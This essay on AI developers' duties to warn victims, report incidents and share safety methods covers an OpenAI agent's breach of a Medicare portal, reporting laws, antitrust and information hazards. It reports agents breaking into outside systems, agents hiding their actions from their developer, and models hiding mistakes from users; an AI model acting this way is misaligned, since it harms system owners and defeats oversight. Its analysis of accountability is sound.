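| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of runs |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September, 6 pm | The agency takes the portal offline |
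| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear of it |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from the date of the breach in the United States. That period includes two different failures. OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice what its agent had done, and then waited at least 29 more to tell the agency.

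In the first period, the developer's monitoring failed. If a duty to warn began only when a developer knew of a danger, developers would benefit from not looking, which is presumably why both section 10 and *Tarasoff* include what the defendant *should* have known. An agent that can browse the internet without the usual safeguards needs a person or another system to monitor it.

The 29-day delay is harder to defend. OpenAI may have had many incidents to sort through, but it should have handled one involving a government health agency first. It owed Services Australia a warning within a day or two, even if it had not finished checking. Until OpenAI warned the agency, the agency could not repair the flaw, and anyone else who found the flaw could use it.

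The email was fairly good: it explained what the model had done, reported no evidence that the model had seen patients' records, and offered a briefing. But OpenAI sent it to an inbox for security tips from the public, which the agency checked only once a day. OpenAI had staff in Australia who could have phoned the agency. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's was not, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian news report.

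Patients had little claim to individual warnings, which would have alarmed them without giving them anything to do. The public had a claim to hear about the incident, but it was fair to make them wait until the portal was offline. The government then took nine days to announce the breach, and during that time the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". So the public's complaint about delay is partly against its own government.

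Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that ministers called the effects of the breach minor. Minor effects are a reason for a mild penalty, but they don't excuse the delay, because the agency needed the warning to check how serious the breach was.

### A promise of regular reports

On 16 September, six days after emailing Services Australia, OpenAI promised to publish regular reports of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had also reported incidents months after they happened.

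Under OpenAI's plan, any employee can flag an incident, and the safety teams then assign it to one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within twelve. It sets no fixed time for complex cases.

Meeting these targets would be a large improvement. OpenAI published six incident reports with the plan. It had discovered the most recent incident 38 days earlier and some of the others 114 days earlier, according to the dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

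But the fixed deadlines apply to the cases where outsiders have the least at stake. In one of the six reports, for example, models had hidden their mistakes from users during training. Varghese notes in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track, because that track is for complex cases, particularly those involving third parties. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI intends to issue an initial notice in these cases "as soon as possible". It makes sense not to fix a publication date, since the victim may need time to repair a flaw, but there should be a deadline for telling the victim. A better rule would be to contact the victim within a day or two and agree with it on when to publish.

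### What the law requires

By early December 2026, California and the European Union had reporting laws in force for frontier developers. New York's RAISE Act was due to take effect within weeks, and Australia had only a plan.

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Death or injury from a stolen model or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes, since January 2026 |
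| New York: RAISE Act | Largely as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | **No**; from 1 January 2027 |
| EU: AI Act | A "serious incident", such as a death, serious damage to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes; duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
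| Australia: plan of 10 November 2026 | An "incident", not yet defined | Australian government | "Rapidly", not yet defined | "Significant", not yet defined | **No**; the government plans a bill for 2027 |

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. For a developer with $40 billion in yearly turnover, the largest EU fine would be $1.2 billion, or 1,200 times California's maximum for one violation.

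Australia has left parts of its plan open, including which companies it covers, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's summary, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Britain has no mandatory reporting of AI incidents or near misses. In November, a parliamentary committee identified this as one of ten gaps, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

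Current laws might not have required either case to be reported. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far from catastrophic. In California, the Hugging Face attack might count as a model deceiving its developer, because the agents tried to hide what they were doing, but only if the deception showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach probably wouldn't count. The Next Web adds that the EU's rules may not cover the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Those rules apply to models on the EU market, and a developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

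None of these four rules requires the developer to tell the victim. In the Medicare case the victim was part of the government, but a private company in Hugging Face's position would have to hope that the official who received the report passed it on. *Tarasoff* shows the danger of relying on this, since the psychologist told the police but nobody warned the victim. Laws on stolen personal data often require companies to notify the people affected, but they do not apply if an agent takes only program files. The moral duty to warn is therefore wider than these statutes, so a developer that obeys them may still wrong someone.

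### False alarms

A developer may object that it can't report every oddity. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which agents had overstepped their bounds. False alarms waste the recipient's time, and people stop paying attention when they receive too many.

How sure a developer must be before warning others depends on how much a false alarm would cost and how much an early warning would save. Suppose checking a false alarm costs an agency $10,000 in staff time, and early warning of a real flaw saves $1 million on average. The warning is then worth sending if there is more than about a 1% chance that the flaw is real. A developer that knows its agent has entered someone's system is well above that threshold.

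The number of incidents is a better argument against reporting them all to a regulator. Spending an hour on each of 20,000 reports would take about ten people a full year. A regulator could instead ask for prompt reports of serious cases and a quarterly summary of the rest. The developer would still write individually to the few outsiders whose systems an agent entered, and should tell them how certain it is.

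### Self-incrimination

A company that reports its own break-in may be giving evidence to prosecutors. Australian police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation of OpenAI, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. But a government review after the breach proposed a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to keep their models from causing harm.

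American law gives companies no privilege against self-incrimination, although their employees have one. Even for individuals, the privilege has limits. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the US Supreme Court upheld a law that requires drivers involved in an accident to stop and give their names. It is clearer still that a driver who has hit someone has a moral duty to call an ambulance, even if the call would reveal who was driving.

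The objection is stronger as a prediction, because fear of penalties may discourage reporting, as Ramakrishnan expects fear of lawsuits to do. Aviation addressed this by protecting honest reporters, but not reckless ones, from penalties. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI proposed something similar in its final report. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that regulators could not penalise a company using information it was required to report, but could still penalise it based on an independent investigation. The November plan did not mention such protection, although the government had accepted a recommendation to explore it.

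This seems a fair bargain if it has a time limit. Under aviation's ten-day rule, OpenAI would have had to report by 22 August at the latest to qualify for protection, and it was at least 19 days late. Protection from fines also need not stop victims from suing for damages.

### Reports that nobody reads

Sending an email does not complete the duty to warn, because the email may go unread, as the Medicare email did for almost 36 hours. The test in Section 10 is whether a warning can reach people who can act on it, so a developer that gets no reply by the next day should telephone. This partly answers the objection that emailing such recipients does no good.

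Those who receive warnings have duties too. NASA employs analysts to read the safety reports that pilots send. A government that fines developers for late reports ought to have staff available at all hours to receive them, and a single address where developers can send them.

Even so, the unread inbox caused little of the delay in the Medicare case. The portal went offline 34 days after the date by which OpenAI had recorded the incident. OpenAI did not tell the agency for the first 29 days, its email then sat unread for about a day and a half, and the agency spent four days, including a weekend, confirming that the flaw was real. OpenAI had offered to provide "supporting evidence", and attaching it to the first email might have shortened that check.

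## Must a developer give rivals the safety methods it has discovered?

Suppose the developer that found the string of nonsense warns its rival, and the rival asks how to repair the flaw. The developer knows how, because 30 of its engineers spent a year developing a training technique that makes models ignore such strings. Answering would mean giving the rival a safety method as well as a warning.

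Unlike the warning, this method was expensive, costing perhaps $20 million to find. It may be a trade secret, which American law defines as information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. It may also win customers, since a bank will pay more for an assistant that criminals can't trick. Scanlon's principle of helpfulness therefore doesn't settle whether the developer must share the method, because the principle covers only favours that involve no real sacrifice.

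Warnings and methods can be hard to separate. If a developer's method is a program that searches for dangerous strings, the developer can warn a rival by sending a list of the strings it finds in the rival's model, without sharing the program.

### Why share a method?

A training technique that makes models safer protects its developer's own model just as well after ten rivals adopt it. Thomas Jefferson made the same point about ideas in 1813, when he wrote that someone can light his candle from yours without leaving you in the dark. If five developers each spend $20 million finding the same technique, they waste $80 million, and the public is exposed to the slower four's less safe models until they find it.

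Sharing safety methods may also protect the developer that shares them. After a serious accident at one AI company, governments might restrict all of them, and customers might not distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) describes how other companies could adopt safety techniques once one company had published them. Amodei presents this as part of a strategy for improving the industry. That is a good reason to publish, but it does not show that anyone may demand publication.

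### Who owns a method?

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people own their labour and come to own unowned things by mixing their labour with them, as long as they leave "enough, and as good" for others. A farmer who fences a field leaves less land for everyone else, but a developer that works out a technique leaves its rivals as free to look for it as before, so the developer seems to meet Locke's condition more easily.

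Nozick applied a version of this condition to a medical researcher who makes a new treatment from chemicals that anyone can buy, and sells it only on his terms. People who can't afford it are no worse off than if he had never made it. But Nozick thought an inventor should have no claim against someone who later makes the same discovery independently. He also thought patents should last roughly as long as others would have taken to invent the same thing. Frontier developers work on similar problems with similar tools, so by this standard a developer's exclusive claim to a method might last only a year or two.

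A developer's discoveries also build on other people's work. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback, and their competitors have built on it since. A company that uses such shared research and contributes nothing in return is free-riding, although it has broken no agreement if the research was shared without conditions.

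Locke himself limited property when someone's life was at stake. In the *First Treatise*, he wrote that a person in extreme want, with no other means to survive, has a "title" to another's surplus. He called this charity, but a title is something the needy person can claim. *Vincent*, the case of the ship and the dock, suggests that such a claim can be combined with ownership by allowing use in an emergency but making the user pay. Similarly, world trade rules allow a government in an emergency to authorise others to make a patented drug without the patent owner's consent, but the owner must receive adequate payment.

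On this reasoning, a developer that owns a safety method may have to license it in an emergency, but it would not have to give it away. Such emergencies are probably rare in AI. If a rival's model helps people make pathogens, the rival can usually switch it off, and it already has a duty to the public to do so. An emergency would arise if the rival refused, or if people had already downloaded the model and the method was a filter they could add to it. The public would then have a claim to the method's use, even though the rival caused the danger and would deserve no favours.

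### Would developers stop looking for methods?

The economist Kenneth Arrow set out the main economic objection to free sharing in a 1962 paper on invention. Information costs a lot to produce but almost nothing to copy. Once it exists, society does best if everyone can use it for free, but a company that expects to earn nothing from it may never produce it.

An invented example shows when this objection holds. Finding a safety method would cost a developer $100 million. The method would prevent $80 million in expected losses from accidents with the developer's own models, and would bring in another $50 million in profit if no rival had it. Each of the developer's four rivals that adopts the method would also reduce the developer's expected losses, because an accident at a rival would hurt the developer's business too.

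| Saving to the finder for each rival that adopts the method | Value to the finder if secret | Value to the finder if shared | What the finder does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $130 million | $88 million | Does the research only if it can keep the method |
| $10 million | $130 million | $120 million | Keeps the method unless obliged to share, but does the research either way |
| $15 million | $130 million | $140 million | Shares by choice |

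(The table leaves the $2 million, $10 million or $15 million out of the secret column because no rival then adopts the method.)

Arrow's worry applies to the first row, where forcing developers to share would leave everyone without the method. A duty to share does the most good in the middle row. If each rival's use of the method would also spare the public $300 million of expected harm, secrecy would cost the public $1.2 billion while making one company $10 million better off.

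Free-riding makes things worse in the middle row. A developer that does the research and shares it gains $20 million after costs, but one that waits for another developer to do it gains $80 million at no cost, so all five may wait. A joint research fund would avoid this if the developers could agree on how much each would pay.

Using Arrow's argument as an excuse also raises a moral problem. The philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that he won't return the child unless the parents pay, and that they should therefore pay. The argument may be good advice for the parents, but it sounds terrible coming from him because he is the one who makes its second step true. A developer that says it will stop safety research if it has to share the results is in a somewhat similar position, at least for research into the dangers of its own models,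 which it owes whether or not rivals copy the results. Arrow's argument is a much better defence of a company that pays for research it doesn't owe.

### Licences, exchanges and delays

In the first row of the table, a modest licence fee could make the research pay for itself. If each of the four rivals paid $5 million, sharing would be worth $108 million to the finder. But Arrow pointed out that a buyer can't judge what information is worth until he has seen it, and by then he has no need to pay for it. An independent evaluator could help by testing the method on the rival's model and reporting only how well it worked.

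A head start is simpler. If a year of exclusive use preserved $30 million of the $50 million in extra profit, the finder would earn at least $110 million. But AI changes so quickly that a filter for last year's models may be of little use on this year's. A head start of a few months would make more sense for a method that prevents serious harm, with no delay in an emergency.

Companies can also swap methods without charging one another. This works well among firms with roughly equal amounts to offer, but it leaves out newcomers and careless companies, which have little to trade and may need the methods most.

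### Volvo's seat belt

Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt, designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, in 1959. It patented the design but let every other carmaker use it for free. In 1967 Bohlin reported on 28,000 accidents involving Volvos in Sweden. People without belts had died at speeds as low as about 12 miles an hour, but nobody wearing the belt had died in a crash below about 60.

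The decision was generous, but it probably cost Volvo less than one might expect from the number of lives saved. Many drivers at the time did not want belts, so an exclusive one would not have sold many cars. Two Americans, Roger Griswold and Hugh DeHaven, had already patented a different three-point belt in 1955, and a rival might have designed a belt that Volvo's patent did not cover. Volvo also gained a reputation for safety that it still advertises. In terms of the example, Volvo had little profit to gain from keeping the method to itself, so its case was fairly close to the third row.

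An AI developer may have more to lose by sharing than a carmaker. A bank might choose one company over another because of a training technique that stops a model from leaking passwords. Rivals also can't copy the technique by looking at the product, as they could with a seat belt, so secrecy protects it for longer.

The belt also shows that giving a safety method away doesn't ensure its use. British drivers didn't have to wear one until 1983, 24 years after Volvo introduced it. Likewise, a developer could publish an effective filter, and a rival could decline to install it because it annoys customers.

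### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. Eighteen months earlier, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake when the same kind of valve stuck open, without serious consequences. The operators at Three Mile Island had not learned the lesson from that incident.

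That December the American utilities that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each plant about every two years. It also circulates reports of accidents and near misses, along with the practices of the best-run plants. INPO gives each plant a confidential grade and shows the chief executives how their plants compare. The industry's insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

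Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The utilities knew that another meltdown anywhere might lead the government to close all their plants, so each gained a lot when the others became safer. They also had little to lose by sharing because most were local monopolies. A utility in Georgia lost no customers when a plant in Ohio adopted its procedures. Both reasons put them in the third row of the table.

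An accident at one frontier developer could hurt the others too, but they compete for customers, investors and staff, so they are unlikely to share as freely as the utilities did. They might still share methods that prevent disasters but don't make a product noticeably better to use, such as ways of securing a test environment.

Sharing within INPO depended on inspections and a regulator as well as goodwill. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding operators asleep on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's two top executives soon left. An AI exchange without inspections or a regulator would have much less power over a careless member. INPO's members could learn from one another, but it kept its inspection reports from the public, including people who lived near the plants.

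### What do frontier developers share?

Developers publish a lot of safety research for anyone to use. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic released Petri, a program that uses AI agents to test other models for deception and similar behaviour. Releasing it probably reduced Anthropic's commercial lead very little.

They also share privately through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 the forum announced that all its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had signed an agreement to exchange information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into them, and worrying capabilities. These are mostly warnings, and the agreement does not oblige a member to explain how it repaired a flaw.

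In 2026 members used the forum to protect their own products. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* describes how the three companies shared information about "adversarial distillation", in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. One of the newspaper's anonymous sources said US officials estimated that this cost American developers billions of dollars in profit each year. The developers also say that the imitations often lack safeguards against helping someone make a deadly pathogen, so the exchange may make the public somewhat safer. But each company would want to stop the copying even if it endangered nobody, so the exchange is poor evidence that developers accept a duty to share. It does show that they can set up a working channel when they want one.

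### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. They published the results that August.

| Tester | Models tested | What they did well | What they did badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Kept to the developer's rules when a user's request conflicted with them | Fell for some tricks that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini resisted; refused up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy |
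| Anthropic | OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better in most tests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much too willing to help testers who posed as criminals, including with drugs and biological weapons |

Claude refused more of the questions than o3 and o4-mini did, so it gave fewer false answers.

Such testing is a compromise between secrecy and sharing. OpenAI learned what Anthropic's tests could find in its models without Anthropic having to share every detail of the tests. A company has little reason to resent such warnings, but these came late for the products then on the market, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 about three weeks before the companies published the findings.

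News of a second arrangement spread in September 2026. The headline of the original report, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*, claims only that the companies came close to a deal. According to *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, a summary by the South Korean broadcaster SBS, the companies and their lawyers worked on a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. A source did not know whether they had completed it before the July attack on Hugging Face, and both companies declined to comment. Other outlets described the negotiations as continuing, including Rai (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, which relied on the same report. There is no good evidence that the companies ever signed.

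The terms were also modest. Each company would have tested models that the other already sold, and promised not to keep the other's data. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, adds that unreleased models were excluded. The July attack involved an unreleased model, so the agreement would not have covered it even if signed. Elon Musk proposed that month that rivals should test one another's models before release, which would do more for safety but expose more secrets.

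Independent evaluators who work inside a company can also check its models without giving a competitor access. But secrecy can limit their work too. thezvi complains that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because the companies have intellectual property to protect.

### What may competitors lawfully exchange?

Developers often mention antitrust law as an obstacle to sharing. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts almost automatically condemn some agreements, such as those between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by a "rule of reason", weighing how much the agreement harms competition against how much it helps.

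Under these rules, the risk depends on what the companies exchange:

| Conduct | Main antitrust concern | Likely risk |
|---|---|---|
| One developer publishes a method on its own | None, because it has made no agreement | Very low |
| Rivals warn one another of attacks and flaws | They might also discuss prices or plans | Low |
| Rivals license methods or test one another's released models | They might shut out smaller firms, or stop competing to find better methods | Fairly low if the terms are narrow |
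| Rivals agree on release dates or on how fast to improve their models | Customers get less competition and later products | High |

The US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in a joint 2014 statement that properly designed exchanges of information about computer security threats are unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that several experts cited an official statement of this kind when the same question came up about AI.

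The history of American carmakers shows why the third row carries some risk. In 1955 they agreed to share their patents on pollution controls without charge. In 1969 the Justice Department sued, alleging that they had used the agreement to delay the controls, since no company could gain by being first. The carmakers settled without admitting this. An agreement to share every safety method could delay AI developers' safety work in the same way, for the reason Arrow gave.

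A good motive doesn't make the fourth row legally safe. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's defence of its ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work, but the court held that the society could not justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself was bad for the public. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that antitrust law might similarly prevent developers from agreeing to pause.

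### The dispute over a waiver

In September 2026 Amodei called for frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. He admitted that some of this would be "legally challenging" and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Three days after the essay appeared, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He compared this to airlines helping one another on safety. Lehane and Amodei may both be right, because Lehane was talking about safety work in general, while Amodei also wanted limits on pace. Sharing a safety method is the kind of work Lehane described,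 and it clearly does not need a waiver.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an antitrust exemption while lobbying for regulations that keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that Amodei's plan would benefit Anthropic at the expense of newcomers. These critics have a strong case against letting the leading developers decide together how fast everyone develops AI, but it hardly applies to giving away a safety method, which would help newcomers most.

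The size of the antitrust exemption that companies wanted is in dispute. Amodei called his narrow, but *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad one that would permit a coordinated slowdown. A much narrower bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

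The campaign against copying suggests that developers' fear of antitrust law is at least partly sincere, and not just a convenient reason to keep secrets. Hindustan Times reports that the companies limited what they shared because they were unsure what the law allowed, even though they stood to save a great deal of money by sharing more. The danger of lawsuits is also real. SBS reports that paying subscribers brought an antitrust class action on 20 September, after Altman, Musk and others endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

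Official guidance could probably remove most of the doubt without an exemption. Felstead's *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026) argues that policymakers already have the tools they need. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust experts on whether competitors should need special protection to slow or coordinate releases. Most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. One warned that industries had often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Although the Chamber is a business lobby, its panel favored less protection than some large developers had requested.

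Several of the experts recommended the business review letter, an existing procedure in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. A developer that cites antitrust law as its reason for not sharing a safety method could request one. It could also publish the method, which requires no agreement with a rival.

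## When is a developer right to withhold safety information?

Besides antitrust law and trade secrets, a developer may have another reason to withhold safety information, which is that publishing it could help people cause harm. Suppose a developer finds a string of nonsense text that makes a rival's model explain how to build a weapon. Publishing the string would alert the rival to the flaw, but it would also show anyone who wants a weapon how to exploit it. The developer owes the rival a warning, but should give it privately.

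In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He lists about thirty types, six of which matter most here.

| Type of hazard | How the harm comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Specific details enable harm | The string itself |
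| Idea | A general idea is enough for a skilled person to work out the rest | News that such strings exist |
| Attention | Publicity points people towards something already known | A developer ranks published flaws by how dangerous they are |
| Enemy | Someone who may wish us harm grows stronger | A criminal learns which safeguard is weakest |
| Competitiveness | A competitor grows stronger, whatever its intentions | A rival copies a training technique |
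| Development | Progress in a field gives people abilities that lead to misuse or accidents | A safety study also shows how to train stronger models |

Leaving out the details doesn't always make a publication safe, because the general idea can be dangerous by itself (an idea hazard), and so can drawing attention to it (an attention hazard). But trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. He also thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, because the benefits of the information are so much larger. A developer that wants to withhold something therefore has to show more than that a criminal could learn from it.

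### Openness about safety and about capability

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom considered what AI developers should publish. His main point was that a developer can be open about some things and closed about others. The industry was more open then. Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that open-source approaches still seemed to be on the rise that year.

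Bostrom worried most about openness in code and scientific ideas. If every developer has the same algorithms, more of them will be close behind the leader. Suppose the leader needs six months to build and test controls for a very powerful system. With a big lead it can take the six months, but in a close race it would lose its place to a less careful developer. Safeguards that make a system slower raise the same problem. And if enough developers are near the front, Bostrom expected at least one of them to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

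A developer that discloses what its systems can do, and what it expects them to do soon, helps governments and the public prepare but may also make competitors hurry. But openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good" to Bostrom, provided it did not reveal too much about other things. He adds that outsiders may be especially useful in safety work, because developers get less objective feedback on safety than on capability and can more easily fool themselves about it.

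The proviso is hard to satisfy. Some safety techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also make models easier to sell. A test for a dangerous ability may also show other developers how to train that ability. Still, a developer can often publish what a safety method does and how well it works while holding back the part that would make models stronger.

In *Clopen AI*, a comment on an early version of Bostrom's paper, Krakovna (2016) points out that many people justifiably fear that closed development would concentrate the power to create AGI and choose its values. Bostrom agreed that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI, but he still concluded that openness about code could increase the risk of catastrophe because it removes the leading developer's chance to slow down.

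### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to produce fake news and fake reviews. Critics replied with two arguments from computer security, that attackers will build their own anyway and that defenders need to study the threat. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that the delay was pointless.

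Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, doubt that these arguments carry over to AI. They compare how much a publication helps people trying to do harm with how much it helps people trying to prevent it.

How much publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have found the information themselves and whether they can use it. It is little help to a government laboratory that would have made the discovery anyway, or to a petty criminal who can't follow the paper. It most helps people who can apply the knowledge but could not have discovered it. Publishing ready-to-run code adds less skilled people to this group.

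Disclosing a danger helps defenders little if they already know about it. Otherwise, the benefit depends on how many people will start looking for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can reach everyone who needs it.

Publishing a software flaw after a short wait usually makes people safer, because the company can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically.

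The case for withholding information is stronger with locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete fix was to replace each building's whole lock system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The case is even clearer with nuclear weapons, since the design of a machine for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

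Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI misuse would often resemble a flaw in a lock more than a flaw in software, because it exploits the way people live. They mention criminals who faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and no software update can change that. Programs that detect AI-generated material help only partly. The team behind Grover, a generator of fake news articles, found that after its detector had removed the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect.

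They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They deliberately left out the other benefits of publication, such as scientific progress and public scrutiny of laboratories, which they say may outweigh the added misuse.

Their paper also predates today's chatbots, and many of the flaws that developers now find are in the models themselves. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can change the model for every user at once, as it would repair a website. If people have downloaded the model, nobody can recall the copies, and a flaw in it is more like the flaw in the locks. A developer that runs its own model could reasonably publish the string of nonsense once it has a lasting repair, but if the model has been downloaded, publishing might never become safe.

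This is one reason to think hard before letting people download a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing advanced models in tiers and deciding how open each release should be based on careful risk assessment and demonstrated safety, rather than ideology or commercial pressure.

### The race model

Information can also do harm even if no criminal obtains it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which teams become more reckless when they learn how strong they and their rivals are.

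Each of n teams has a strength, c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses how careful to be, from s = 0 (no precautions) to s = 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's choice, so only the winner's caution affects the risk.

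A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

µ measures how much strength matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops all its precautions gains at most one point. That gain rarely decides the race if teams' strengths range from 0 to 10, but nearly always does if they range from 0 to 0.1.

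Suppose none of the n teams knows any team's strength, even its own, and all choose the same safety level s. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so no team has a reason to change its safety at that level.

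If each team knows only its own strength, weak teams take more risks and strong ones take more care. If all teams know each other's strength, the leader's caution depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. Let s be the leader's level of caution, which is also its chance of success if it wins. The second team can overtake by being less careful than the leader by slightly more than Δ, which gives it about an s − Δ chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team, where its own success is worth 1 and e is how much less it values the leader's success. The two options are equally good for the second team at s = Δ/e, so the leader can be that careful without tempting it to overtake.

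| What the teams know | Winner's safety (never above 1) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en |
| Their own strength, x | x/k, where k = en − e + 1 | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k) if µ is below k; otherwise k^n/((n + 1)µ^n) |
| Everyone's strength | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is below e; otherwise add (µ − e)^(n+1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) |

Putting numbers into these formulas gives the following chances of disaster:

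| Race | Teams know nothing | Know their own strength | Know everyone's strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
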